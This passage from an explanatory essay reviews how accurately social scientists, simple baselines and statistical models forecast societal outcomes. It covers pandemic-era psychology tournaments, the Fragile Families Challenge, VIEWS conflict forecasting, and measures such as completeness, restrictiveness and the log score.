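Researchers had developed their theories in fairly stable decades, so a once-in-a-century pandemic may be a poor time to judge them. The Forecasting Collaborative replies that it deliberately chose the crisis as a stress test, since change was likely to be large enough to measure and theories about disease and isolation should have been relevant. It concedes that scientists might do better in normal times. But the baselines would also do better then, so a calm year would not necessarily have improved the scientists' standing.

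The volunteers may also have been unusually bad forecasters. The organisers think this is unlikely because they recruited successful researchers from various fields and career stages, but they accept that only a random sample could rule it out. They offered co-authorship and published rankings but no money for accuracy. They cite the low drop-out rate between the tournaments as a sign that teams were motivated anyway, but this is not entirely convincing because only 44% of the original teams updated their forecasts when invited to. Most teams had never taken part in a forecasting tournament before, so the results describe social scientists without much practice.

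The most serious objection is that psychologists mostly study individuals and small groups, often in laboratories, while forecasters in the tournaments had to predict averages over a whole country. The organisers give this as one likely reason for the poor forecasts, along with two others: published effects are often exaggerated, and graduate courses teach students to explain data they already have rather than to predict new data. They add that some national trends may be largely random, in which case no theory could do much better than a simple rule. They advise asking first whether a theory is suitable for predicting society-wide change at all. If it isn't, a bad forecast is evidence that someone misapplied the theory, not that the theory is wrong about individuals.

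The data also have weaknesses. Twitter posts are an indirect measure of life satisfaction, and the visitors to Project Implicit are volunteers. But noise in the data does not seem to have been the main problem. If it had been, the best-measured series should have been the easiest to predict. Party support, which was measured by many nationally representative polls, was among the hardest, while the Project Implicit measures of gender stereotypes were among the easiest.

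The choice of baselines could have favoured either side. Forecasting specialists have stronger methods than these three, and using them would have made the scientists look worse. The organisers' own check shows that the plain historical average would have done the same for life satisfaction. The organisers say they preferred rules that are common in forecasting or in the social sciences.

### Psychologists' judgements about the pandemic

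If the pandemic was too unpredictable, scientists should at least have been able to say afterwards how society had changed. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023), a companion study by some of the same researchers, tested this. It also looked at the kind of predictions that scientists make in public, without the data that the tournament teams received. Grossmann, a co-author, said in PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) that little had been known about how scientists anticipate major risks such as pandemics.

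The team first collected 719 statements about the pandemic that 213 psychologists had made in newspapers and magazines between March and May 2020. About 28% were predictions, and 27% fell outside the speaker's area of expertise. Nearly half came with no justification. When psychologists gave one, they usually pointed to current events, such as people hoarding toilet paper, and referred to research only 21% of the time. Journalists may have cut references to research, but the share was about the same in articles psychologists had written themselves.

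In April and early May 2020, Hutcherson and colleagues asked 717 scientists, about 80% of them psychologists, how various aspects of American life would change. They mainly scored the direction of change, because psychological theories usually predict whether something will rise or fall rather than by how much. The table gives the percentage of scientists who got the direction right for each measure with good data.

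| Measure | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 89% | 9% |
| Political polarization | 73% | – |
| Trust in other people | 61% | – |
| Charitable giving | 59% | 38% |
| Violent crime | 54% | 65% |
| Traditionalism | 50% | – |
| Concern about climate change | 42% | – |
| Individualism | 35% | – |
| Loneliness | 17% | 21% |
| Life satisfaction | 13% | – |
| Birth rate | – | 54% |

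On average, scientists were right 50.5% of the time about the first six months, no better than a coin toss, and 35.1% of the time about the first year. Even when they had the direction right, they usually expected too large a change. A sample of 394 Americans without their training did about as well, and scientists who considered themselves experts on a topic were no more accurate than those who didn't.

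However, the scientists largely agreed with each other about depression, loneliness and life satisfaction, so they were not guessing at random. They happened to be right about depression and wrong about the other two. When forecasters share their errors, how precisely we can estimate their accuracy depends more on the number of measures than on the number of people. The confidence interval around 50.5% (49.0 to 51.7) is narrow because there were hundreds of scientists, but the study covered only ten measures, and a different ten might have given a much higher or lower figure. Hutcherson and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of measures limits their conclusions.

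In late October and early November 2020, the team asked 270 scientists and 411 members of the public how the same things had changed over the previous six months. The scientists were right 51.9% of the time, only slightly more often than those who had tried in the spring to predict the changes. They were mostly wrong about the same measures as the spring forecasters, and their answers were more extreme. Unforeseeable events can't explain these errors, because the events had already happened. Much of the relevant data was not yet public, so the scientists probably relied on the news and their own lives, like everyone else. Even with a good theory, it is hard to forecast loneliness without knowing its current level.

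In a survey of 203 Americans in March 2021, respondents expected psychologists to predict social change more accurately than politicians, ordinary people and most other kinds of scientist, and preferred to follow psychologists' recommendations.

Low scores in this study are also weak evidence against theories of how pandemics affect people. Hutcherson and colleagues measured change from April or early May 2020, when much of the country had already spent several weeks in lockdown. Suppose life satisfaction fell sharply in March and had partly recovered by October. A psychologist who expected the pandemic to make people less satisfied would have been right about its effect, but her prediction of a further fall would have counted as wrong. To measure the effect, researchers would have needed to know how satisfied Americans would have been in October without a pandemic, and they had no control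 group from which to estimate this.

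## Life outcomes and armed conflict: other contests against simple baselines

The teams in the Forecasting Collaborative had only a few years of monthly figures, so richer data might have helped them. Forecasters in contests on life outcomes and armed conflict had thousands of variables or decades of records, but the best entries beat simple rules only slightly, if at all.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

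The Fragile Families and Child Wellbeing Study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Researchers surveyed the families at the child's birth and at ages 1, 3, 5, 9 and 15. They interviewed parents, teachers and eventually the children, visited homes, and tested the children's vocabulary and reading. In 2017, when the study's team had the answers from age 15 but had not yet released them, Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues held a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge, which they describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020).

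Participants received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grade point average (GPA) and grit, the household's material hardship, eviction, job loss by the main caregiver, and the caregiver's participation in job training. The organisers gave teams the outcomes for half of the families so they could train their models. They used some of the remaining outcomes for a public leaderboard and hid the rest until the contest ended. The task was easier than true forecasting, because teams could learn from other children who had already reached 15.

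The organisers scored the predictions of 160 teams with R²:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error of predicting the training average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average has an R² of 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. R² compares squared errors, so these scores overstate how much the models reduced the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error). Compared with predicting the average, an R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only about 11%, and an R² of 0.05 reduces it by 2.5%.

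Salganik and colleagues also tested a benchmark with four predictors chosen by an expert. Three were the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born. The fourth was the outcome itself, or a close proxy, at age 9. The best submissions were only somewhat more accurate than this benchmark, and many submissions were less accurate. Choosing those four variables from thousands took expert knowledge, so the narrow margin counts against complex models more than against sociology.

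The submissions also resembled each other. For every outcome, the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best submission was to the truth, so averaging them helped little. Nearly all the teams did well on the same families and badly on the same few, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades. For eviction, this is because only 6% of the training families had experienced it. A model that gives every family a low probability is therefore nearly right about most of them and badly wrong about the rest. Layoffs and job training were more common, at 21% and 23%, and *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that such differences make R² hard to compare across outcomes.

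Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, offered two explanations in an article from Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020). Either luck matters a great deal in people's lives, or social scientists' theories are missing important variables. She thought it was too early to know which.

### Why life outcomes resist prediction

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, looked for the answer by interviewing families from the study. They first divided a model's error into two parts:

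expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Suppose three children's families gave identical answers to every question up to age 9, but the children have GPAs of 2, 3 and 4 at age 15. A model that sees only those answers has to predict the same GPA for all three. The best prediction is their average, 3, which leaves a mean squared error of 0.67, called the irreducible error. If the model predicts 2.5 instead, the mean squared error is 0.92, and the additional 0.25 is learning error.

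The team spoke to 73 people in 40 families, and deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the winning model had predicted. One of them, Charles, attended an online school and usually worked in the family dining room, where his parents could supervise him. In the term for which the survey recorded his grades, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. The model had predicted a GPA of 3.15, but his was 1.75. His mother then stopped him from working downstairs, and his grades recovered. Even a detailed survey at age 9 could not have recorded what he would do in the basement years later.

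Other causes existed before age 9, but the survey didn't measure them. One girl, Lola, got to school reliably while her mother was in difficulty because an elderly neighbour got her ready each morning. The survey also measured some things too coarsely. Children rated how close they felt to their mothers, but the lowest answer was "not very close", so a girl whose mother fought with her and threw her out of the house was in the same category as children with much milder problems. Error from these two sources is irreducible only for a given set of variables, so better questions could reduce it.

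Learning error arises because the models had too few families to learn from. Even if an expert cut the 12,942 variables to 1,000, a linear model that included every pair of variables would have 500,500 parameters, and the teams had only 2,121 families with known GPAs to estimate them from. Following more families would reduce the learning error but leave the irreducible error unchanged. Asking more questions would reduce the irreducible error but could increase the learning error, because the model would have more to learn from the same number of families.

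The interviews show that all these sources of error exist, but not how much each contributes. The lead interviewers did not know the children's predicted or actual grades. But the families knew how the children had turned out, and hindsight makes it easy to find a cause. Some children with a neighbour like Lola's may have done badly, and many teenagers play video games and still get good grades.

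### Hundreds of outcomes, and births in the Netherlands

The six outcomes could have been unusually hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, therefore used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected model did no better than predicting the average.

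Their baseline required no expertise. For each outcome, a program found the variable most closely related to it and fitted a simple regression. The elaborate procedure improved on this by a median of 0.01 in R². Even for the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median improvement was only 0.06. The most predictable outcomes included height, weight, household income and whether the child's parents were married to each other, all of which tend to persist or follow a regular course. These results are provisional because the team has analyzed only half of the families so far and plans to repeat the analysis on the other half.

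Height was an exception, with an R² of 0.62 for the selected model and 0.33 for the baseline, which used only the child's sex. But when Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9 to the baseline, it also reached 0.62. A large margin over a baseline may therefore mean only that the baseline left out an obvious variable.

PreFer, a Dutch contest, tests how well researchers can predict who will have children. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes its two data sources. The LISS panel surveys a random sample of the Dutch population and covers many factors linked to fertility. The official registers cover everyone in the country but contain less varied information. The contest can therefore help separate the effect on predictions of having data on more people from the effect of asking better questions.

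Related work suggests that the questions asked can matter more than the amount of data. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than much larger register data, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Unlike the thousands of variables in the Fragile Families data, this one question clearly improved predictions, perhaps because having a child is more often a decision than getting evicted or losing a job.

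### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Another difficulty in forecasting armed conflict is that most places are at peace in most months. The Violence Early-Warning System (VIEWS), a research project based in Norway and Sweden, forecasts deaths in state-based conflict, in which at least one side is a government. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the project's first competition, in which fifteen teams predicted how the number of deaths in Africa would change, including in the months from October 2020 to March 2021.

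Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that a forecast of "no change" beat most of these entries on common measures of accuracy. But on one score, which added a penalty for predicting the wrong direction, the no-change forecast for October 2020 beat every country-level entry.

For a country at peace, a "no change" forecast means zero deaths. Suppose such a country has a 95% chance of no deaths in a given month and a 5% chance of 200. The expected number of deaths is then 10. The table compares a forecast of zero with a forecast of 10.

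| Forecast | Average absolute error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 deaths | 10 | 2,000 |
| 10 deaths | 19 | 1,900 |

Zero is by far the better forecast by absolute error, because it is exactly right 95% of the time. By squared error, 10 is slightly better because of the rare month with 200 deaths. Neither forecast shows the small risk of a much worse month, which an aid agency needs to know about.

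VIEWS therefore asked for probabilities in its 2023/24 challenge. A team could submit up to 1,000 possible numbers of deaths for each place and month, so it could express the risk in the example as 950 zeros and 50 values of 200. Thirteen teams submitted 24 entries. They forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 by country, by grid cells about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or both. They also made predictions for 2018 to 2023 from earlier data. Past observations were zero 87% of the time for countries and 99% of the time for grid cells.

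### How the score changes the ranking

Hegre and colleagues chose three scores. Lower is better for each of them:

- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the main one, measures how far the whole set of predicted values is from the actual number. If a team predicts a single number, it equals the absolute error.
- The log score depends only on the probability the team gave to the range that contains the actual number, such as 0, 1–2 or 101–250 deaths. VIEWS reverses its usual sign.
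- The interval score is the width of the range that should contain the outcome 90% of the time, plus 20 points for every death by which the actual number falls outside it.

The organisers applied these scores to several simple rules. The table gives the averages at the country level for 2018 to 2023.

| Rule | CRPS | Log score | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.8 | 1.59 | 1,137 |
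| Last observed value, with some random variation | 158.2 | 1.14 | 3,137 |
| Random values from any country in the past 20 years | 56.2 | 1.14 | 1,101 |
| The same country's values from the past 12 months ("Conflictology") | 49.4 | 0.65 | 874 |

The last-value rule comes last by a wide margin on CRPS and the interval score, but ties for second place on the log score. Most of that margin comes from 2023, when its CRPS was 679, compared with 54 for a forecast of zero. Hegre and colleagues say that the last-value rule did not predict new wars from 2021 to 2023, but that can't explain its result for 2023. The CRPS for a forecast of zero equals the average number of deaths, which was 54, so the last-value rule could only have scored 679 by predicting far too many. It had carried the figures for October 2022 forward through all of 2023. Over the other five years, its CRPS averaged 54.0, slightly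 better than the 57.5 for zero. The error in 2023 had little effect on the log score, which ignores how far a forecast is from the truth.

The choice of score also determines how much knowledge can improve a forecast's score. In the peaceful-country example, a forecaster who knew the risk exactly would average a CRPS of 9.5, only 5% better than the 10 for predicting zero. On the log score as VIEWS calculates it, she would average about 0.30, roughly 40% better than the 0.51 for predicting zero.

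The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) reported the standings as of February 2025, partway through the forecast period. The Conflictology rule was ahead of every entry for both countries and grid cells, though the best country-level models were close behind. The organisers had added it after the challenge began, on the scoring committee's advice, so most teams had not set out to beat it. Two participants, Simon Drauz and Friederike Becker, had submitted a model based on the same idea from the start.

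Conflictology leads the rankings despite a serious weakness. It assigns zero probability to a new war in any country that has had no conflict deaths for 12 months. Yet Hegre and colleagues consider early warnings most useful before large-scale violence breaks out in places that have seen little of it. Such outbreaks are too rare to affect the average score much in a typical year, so a model that gave some warning of them could rank below conflictology and still be more useful to an aid agency.

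### Weak theories and hard problems

By 2020, researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using the Fragile Families data, but models built on the same data could not accurately predict the six outcomes. Salganik and colleagues see several ways to reconcile these facts. Perhaps sociologists understand children's lives less well than they think. Or perhaps predicting individuals is a poor test of understanding, which can also come from describing groups or identifying causes. Existing theories could also be correct but incomplete, because they don't explain why lives are so unpredictable.

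A simple calculation supports the second view. Suppose a theory correctly predicts that children in one kind of family have an average GPA of 3.1 and those in another kind have 2.7. If the groups are equally large and grades within each have a standard deviation of 0.7, predicting each child's GPA from their group gives an R² of only about 0.08. A difference of 0.4 grade points would matter to parents and schools, and a large study could measure it precisely. But it does little to help predict any one child's GPA, because most of the variation is within the groups.

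The 160 submissions may have been similar because the teams had reached the limit of what anyone could predict from the data, or because they all trained their models on the same families and shared the same learning errors. A more direct test than comparing submissions is to change the information and see whether accuracy improves, as it did in the Dutch fertility research. A theory that people's plans determine when they have children would have had little chance of improving predictions from register data, because the registers don't record plans. With the survey data, the theory would have identified some of the best predictors.

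Many entries in the conflict competitions, like many in the Forecasting Collaborative, relied on past data instead of a theory. But even a theory of why wars begin that gave exactly the right risk for the peaceful country in the example would improve on the CRPS of a zero forecast by only 5%. A poor theory could have an equally small margin on a problem where much more improvement was possible. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need to estimate how accurate the best possible forecast would have been.

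## Measuring how much a theory adds to a forecast

The best R² for children's grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, about 0.2, could be a poor result or nearly as good as anyone could have achieved with the same data. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed a measure called completeness that separates the two possibilities. It is the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a theory delivers:

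completeness = (baseline error − theory error) ÷ (baseline error − irreducible error)

Suppose the baseline has a mean squared error of 0.040, the theory has an error of 0.030, and the best possible prediction would still have an error of 0.020, the irreducible error. The theory has removed 0.010 of the 0.020 that could be removed, so it is 50% complete. Measured against a prediction with no error, it would be only 25% complete, because 0.010 is a quarter of the baseline's 0.040.

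### Estimating the best possible forecast

Researchers can calculate the first two errors directly but have to estimate the irreducible error. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), illustrates this with an experiment on risk. 179 students in Zurich were shown 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes, and named the lowest certain payment they would prefer to playing each one.

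Almost every student valued every lottery, so Fudenberg and colleagues could build a lookup table. They calculated the average value of each lottery from nine-tenths of the answers and used these averages to predict the remaining tenth. They repeated this until they had predicted every answer. With enough data, no rule that uses only the prizes and their probabilities can beat the table, because the remaining error comes from students valuing the same lottery differently.

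Fudenberg and colleagues compared two theories with a baseline, the lottery's expected value (its average payout over many plays). In expected utility theory, extra money can matter less to people who already have more. Cumulative prospect theory adds that people may give a probability too much or too little weight.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
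| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory reduced the baseline's error by only 35%, but the lookup table in the last row shows that hardly any further improvement was possible. In other problems, even a tiny improvement can be a large share of what is achievable. When people tried to imitate a fair coin, a constant forecast of 50% for the eighth flip had a mean squared error of 0.25, and a lookup table based on the first seven flips had an error of 0.244. A theory with an error of 0.247 would therefore be about half complete.

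When a theory is nearly complete, new information improves forecasts more than a new formula does. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries, then predicted their answers to the other 45 separately for each group. The lookup table's error fell to about 55. Economists have found nearly complete theories for several other laboratory problems, including the average rate of cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, according to *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025).

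A lookup table needs many observations of the same case, so it can't be used for the Fragile Families data, where thousands of variables make almost every family unique. Researchers can use the error of a flexible machine-learning model instead, but that error will be higher than the lowest achievable error, which makes the theory look more complete than it is. If the best available model in the first example had an error of 0.025 instead of 0.020, the theory would appear to be 67% complete.

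Completeness also depends on which experiments researchers run. Fudenberg and colleagues tested a theory that assumes people playing unfamiliar games differ in how many steps ahead they reason. The theory was about two-thirds complete on two large sets of games. It was 97% complete on another set, where one action was by far the best reply to an opponent who chose at random. A researcher who had run only games of that kind would have concluded that there was almost nothing left to explain.

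### Theories that would fit almost any data

The version of prospect theory for lotteries with gains has three parameters, which are numbers that researchers adjust to fit the data as closely as possible. Its 95% could mean that it describes people well, or that it is flexible enough to fit any behavior. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, January 2026) distinguishes these explanations by fitting theories to invented data.

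They generated random values for 25 lotteries and kept only those that met two conditions. Each value had to lie between the two prizes, and a lottery with better prizes or better odds had to be worth more. They then fitted the theory to each invented data set as well as possible and calculated its restrictiveness:

restrictiveness = average error of the theory on invented data ÷ average error of the baseline on invented data

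A theory that can fit anything scores 0 for restrictiveness, and one that fits invented data no better than the baseline scores 1. Prospect theory scored 0.28, so it removed 72% of the baseline's error on the invented data, compared with 95% on the real answers. A rival theory, disappointment aversion, assumes that people particularly dislike outcomes worse than the sure payment they would have accepted. It was more restrictive, at 0.47, but it also ruled out some of the students' actual behavior and was only 27% complete.

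Much of prospect theory's flexibility comes from the way it converts a probability p into a weight:

weight = δp^γ ÷ (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

The 2020 version of the paper by Fudenberg, Gao and Liang gives best-fitting values of about 0.6 for δ and 0.5 for γ. If people value money in proportion to its amount, a 10% chance of winning 100 is then worth about 17 to them, and a 90% chance is worth about 64. But with the same δ and a γ of 0.8, the 10% chance is worth only about 9, less than its expected value of 10. The formula therefore predicts that people overvalue long shots only for some parameter values.

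The number of parameters in a theory is a poor guide to its flexibility. In the same 2020 version, a one-parameter theory of games was 73% complete and had a restrictiveness of 0.93. The theory assumes that people choose an action more often the better it does against an opponent who plays at random. It was less complete than prospect theory was for lotteries, but little of its success comes from flexibility.

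Counting how many data sets a theory can fit exactly is also a misleading way to measure how restrictive it is. If an experiment has two results, each between 0 and 1, every possible outcome is a point in a square. One theory allows every point at which the second result is higher than the first. Another divides the square into a fine chessboard and allows only the black squares. Both fit half of all possible outcomes exactly, but the chessboard theory can fit the rest almost exactly, because every white square is next to a black one. Fudenberg and colleagues estimate its restrictiveness at 0.02, compared with about 0.30 for the other theory.

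One weakness of restrictiveness is that it depends on what researchers count as conceivable data, and there is no single correct choice. The choice made little difference for prospect theory. When Fudenberg and colleagues dropped the condition about better lotteries in the 2020 version of their paper, prospect theory's restrictiveness rose only from 0.29 to 0.35.

### The log score and experiments that separate theories

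Many forecasts are probabilities that a hypothesis will hold up. The log score of such a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so higher is better. Comparing two forecasters' log scores shows how much information one has that the other lacks, measured in bits if the logarithms are to base 2.

Suppose Ana gives an experiment an 80% chance of success and Ben gives it 60%. If it succeeds, Ana's score is 0.415 bits higher than Ben's, because log₂(0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 0.415. If it fails, she scores 1 bit lower, because she gave failure 20% and he gave it 40%. If her 80% is correct, her expected advantage is:

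0.8 × 0.415 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.13 bits

The same reasoning works for any number of outcomes. If Ana's probabilities p are correct, her expected score is the sum of p × log p over the outcomes. Ben's probabilities are q, so his expected score is the sum of p × log q. Subtracting one from the other gives:

expected advantage = sum of p × log(p ÷ q)

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how much more information Ana has than Ben. It is never negative, and it is zero only if they give the same probabilities. In their proof, Fudenberg and colleagues compare a theory's forecast with the true probabilities in the same way, so the log score can also measure how far a theory's forecast is from the best possible one.

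The formula needs the correct probabilities, which nobody knows in practice. If the true chance of success were 70%, Ana and Ben would score almost equally. If it were 60%, Ana would score 0.15 bits worse than Ben on average. Ana's confidence that she knows more than Ben therefore can't replace a record of results.

Such a record has to be long if the forecasters nearly agree. Even if Ana's probabilities are correct for every experiment, she and Ben would need about 74 experiments like this one before her expected lead reached twice its standard error. If she said 90% and he said 10%, three would be enough. If both said 80%, no number of experiments could separate them, because they would always get the same score.

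If two theories both give an experiment an 80% chance of success and a naive baseline gives it 50%, a success is evidence for both theories over the baseline. It supports what the theories have in common but doesn't help choose between them. Researchers comparing two theories therefore often look for cases where their predictions differ.

The log score also gives a forecaster minus infinity for assigning 0% to something that happens. If a theory implies that players will never choose some action, its supporters have to add an assumption about how often people make mistakes before anyone can usefully score the theory.

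### A market on rival theories of innovation

DARPA's Next Generation Social Science programme (NGS2) aimed to resolve conflicts between theories that each look plausible. In one of its projects, Diego-Rosell and colleagues tested rival theories about what motivates groups to innovate under competition and uncertainty. More than 3,000 people played Boomtown, an online game in which groups try to maximise their resources.

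In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to forecast whether 22 of the project's hypotheses would be supported. A hypothesis counted as supported if the effect was in the predicted direction and the data were at least ten times as likely under the hypothesis as under the alternative. The forecasters first answered a survey, and 39 of them then traded in prediction markets.

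Only six of the 22 hypotheses were supported, although the average final price implied that about 13 would be. Prices averaged 0.65 for those six and 0.56 for the other 16, so the traders may have had some ability to tell them apart, but the correlation of 0.31 between prices and outcomes was not statistically significant. The survey's correlation was 0.14. On the log score, the final prices did about 0.08 bits per hypothesis worse than always forecasting 50%. The traders also failed to anticipate the largest effects. For one hypothesis, the market forecast was 0.28 SD and the actual effect was 2.57 SD.

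With so few hypotheses, the study could easily have failed to show that the market was useful even if it was. Viganola and colleagues calculated that if the market had been as informative as earlier ones on replications, they would have had only a 51% chance of detecting this at their strict significance threshold. Averaging prices over the second half of the trading period raised the correlation to 0.48. They also cite an earlier project in which forecasts of new studies' effect sizes correlated at 0.71 with the results, so new experiments are not always this hard to predict.

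The experiment was designed to distinguish between theories, but the market prices don't show how well any one theory forecasts, because each price combined the views of traders who may have believed different theories, or none. The experimental results are more direct evidence about the theories, though a hypothesis could miss the threshold just because the data were inconclusive. To score the theories' forecasts, someone would have had to work out the probability each theory implied for each of the 22 hypotheses.

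### From a theory to a number

Deriving such a probability takes several steps, and a forecast can go wrong at any of them. In a public goods game, for example, four players might each receive 20 coins and decide how many to put into a common pot. The organisers double the pot and divide it equally. Each coin in the pot returns only half a coin to the player who gave it, so everyone is tempted to give nothing. In some versions, players can pay 1 coin to take 3 coins away from someone else. One theory might be that people contribute more when others can punish them.

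To predict whether punishment makes the players richer, a forecaster needs auxiliary assumptions, which are claims that the prediction requires but the theory doesn't contain. For example, she has to assume that players understand the rules and that they punish people who contribute little instead of taking revenge on people who punished them.

She also needs parameter values. Suppose the average contribution is 10 coins without punishment, so players end up with 30 coins on average. With punishment, the average contribution rises to 14, which gives players an average of 34 coins before any fines. The final amount depends on how much the players spend punishing each other.

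| Average spending on punishment | Average loss from spending and fines | Final coins per player | Change from no punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 coins | 2 | 32 | +2 |
| 1 coin | 4 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 coins | 8 | 26 | −4 |

Contributions rise in every row, so the theory is true in all of them. But a forecaster who expects players to spend half a coin predicts a gain, while one who expects them to spend 2 coins predicts a loss.

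Fitted completeness hides this difficulty, because researchers estimate the parameters from part of the same data set before they score the theory. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) describes a method that is closer to real forecasting. The researcher draws many sets of parameter values without using the experiment's data, makes predictions from each set, and averages the errors. She can also average the predictions first and score the result. With squared error, the error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average error of the individual predictions, which is also why averaging helps a crowd of forecasters.

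Finally, the forecaster uses her own judgement. She may think that people who play online are less patient than the students in earlier experiments, or she may distrust the theory and move her forecast towards zero. The economists who predicted the wallet experiment evidently did something like this. Asking several people to derive a forecast from the theory separately can show how much of a forecast comes from the theory. If their numbers differ widely, their own assumptions matter more than the theory.

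A true theory can forecast badly even when its implications are derived correctly. Suppose a theory correctly implies that letters to parents raise school attendance, and the true effect is 0.05 SD. Its supporters use an estimate from a pilot study as their forecast. The estimate has a standard error of 0.10 SD, so their expected squared error is 0.10², or 0.01. Someone who wrongly believes that letters do nothing predicts zero and has a squared error of 0.05², or 0.0025, a quarter as large. The supporters would need more than four times as much pilot data to do better on average.

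A false theory can also forecast well. In a school that gives tutors to struggling pupils, pupils with tutors will tend to have lower grades. A theory that tutoring lowers grades would help predict who does badly. Its predictions would fail if the school assigned tutors at random.

### The dispute over prediction and explanation

Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that explanation and prediction are different goals and need different models. A model meant for explanation should represent the causes as correctly as possible. Leaving out a real cause may still improve predictions if its effect is small and the data are noisy or scarce, because a bad estimate of the effect would add more error than omitting the cause.

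The best case for putting explanation first is that many decisions depend on knowing a cause. A government deciding whether to pay for tutors needs to know what tutoring does, which it can't learn from an accurate list of the pupils who will struggle. The difficulty of predicting individual lives also shows that a cause can be real and worth acting on even if it accounts for little of the variation in an outcome. On this view, researchers should not give up a causal claim that experiments support just because it contributes little to forecasts.

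In *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, Yarkoni and Westfall (2017) argue that psychologists' focus on explanation has produced elaborate theories of mental mechanisms that have little ability to predict what people will do. A model that researchers build and test on the same data will fit chance patterns along with real ones. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that works has the same effect. For example, a researcher who tests 20 irrelevant personality traits can expect one to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and she could probably find an explanation for the result. Checking whether the trait predicts behaviour in new people would expose the mistake.

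This argument applies to explanations too, which is its strongest part. If a theory has only accounted for results its supporters already knew, they have little reason to believe they have found a cause. Yarkoni and Westfall expect that paying more attention to prediction will lead to better explanations in the long run.

The disagreement is smaller than it appears. Shmueli also recommends predictive tests, partly because they let researchers compare theories and see how far a theory is from being useful in practice. Researchers also pursue both goals, explanation and prediction, when they forecast the effect of an intervention. Someone who claims that tutoring raises grades should be able to predict at least the direction of the effect when a school assigns tutors at random.

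Hofman, Watts and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science*, call for more work that combines the two. Explanatory studies often estimate the effect of one cause without testing how well the model predicts outcomes. Predictive studies usually test a model on data similar to the data used to fit it. The paper uses the term integrative modelling for predicting outcomes in situations that have changed, for example because someone has intervened. Testing theories this way would expose the false theory of tutoring and show how much a true theory leaves unexplained.

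This standard is demanding for theories that predict only a direction, because researchers have to supply the missing assumptions and parameter values. When they can't, they can still test the direction, but they should compare the result with a simple baseline. If nearly all interventions in a field have small positive effects, someone who always predicts a positive effect will usually be right without any theory.

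### Punishment in 360 versions of a game

Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Watts, ran a large study that meets much of this standard. They varied 14 features of public goods games, such as the length of the game and whether players could communicate. They ran 360 experimental conditions, chosen from the many possible combinations, with 7,100 participants who made 147,618 decisions. MIT Sloan (2026), where two of the researchers worked, calls the study the first empirical demonstration of this approach, known as integrative experiment design.

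Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on players' earnings ranged from a 43% improvement to a 44% reduction. Someone who predicted higher earnings from the theory that punishment makes people contribute would therefore have been badly wrong about some games. Communication was the most important of the 14 features, and it also changed the effect of other features. Longer games made punishment more effective, but how much more depended on whether players could communicate.

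The team built models of these patterns and tested them on new experiments. For comparison, they collected human forecasts, some through *Predicting the effect of peer punishment on cooperation*, a 2024 survey on the Social Science Prediction Platform. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* reports that the models predicted the effects of punishment more accurately than laypeople or experts on the subject.

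The statistical models had an advantage because the team had developed them with data from thousands of people playing closely related games. The forecasters had only what they already knew and how well each group had cooperated without punishment. The result shows that data from many versions of a game can be more useful for forecasting than expertise. It doesn't show which theories of punishment are wrong, because the forecasters, like the traders in the innovation market, gave their own opinions rather than the predictions of particular theories.

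The study does make those theories easier to test. Because the 360 conditions cover a wide range of games, a theorist can't make a theory look nearly complete by choosing only the games that suit it. The models also give an estimate of how accurate a forecast can be. If supporters of a theory derived predictions for the same new games, researchers could calculate the theory's improvement over a forecast of no effect as a share of the models' improvement. That share would probably overstate the theory's completeness, since better models may be possible, but it would allow a fair comparison between rival theories on the same games.

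## Language models as forecasters of social-science experiments

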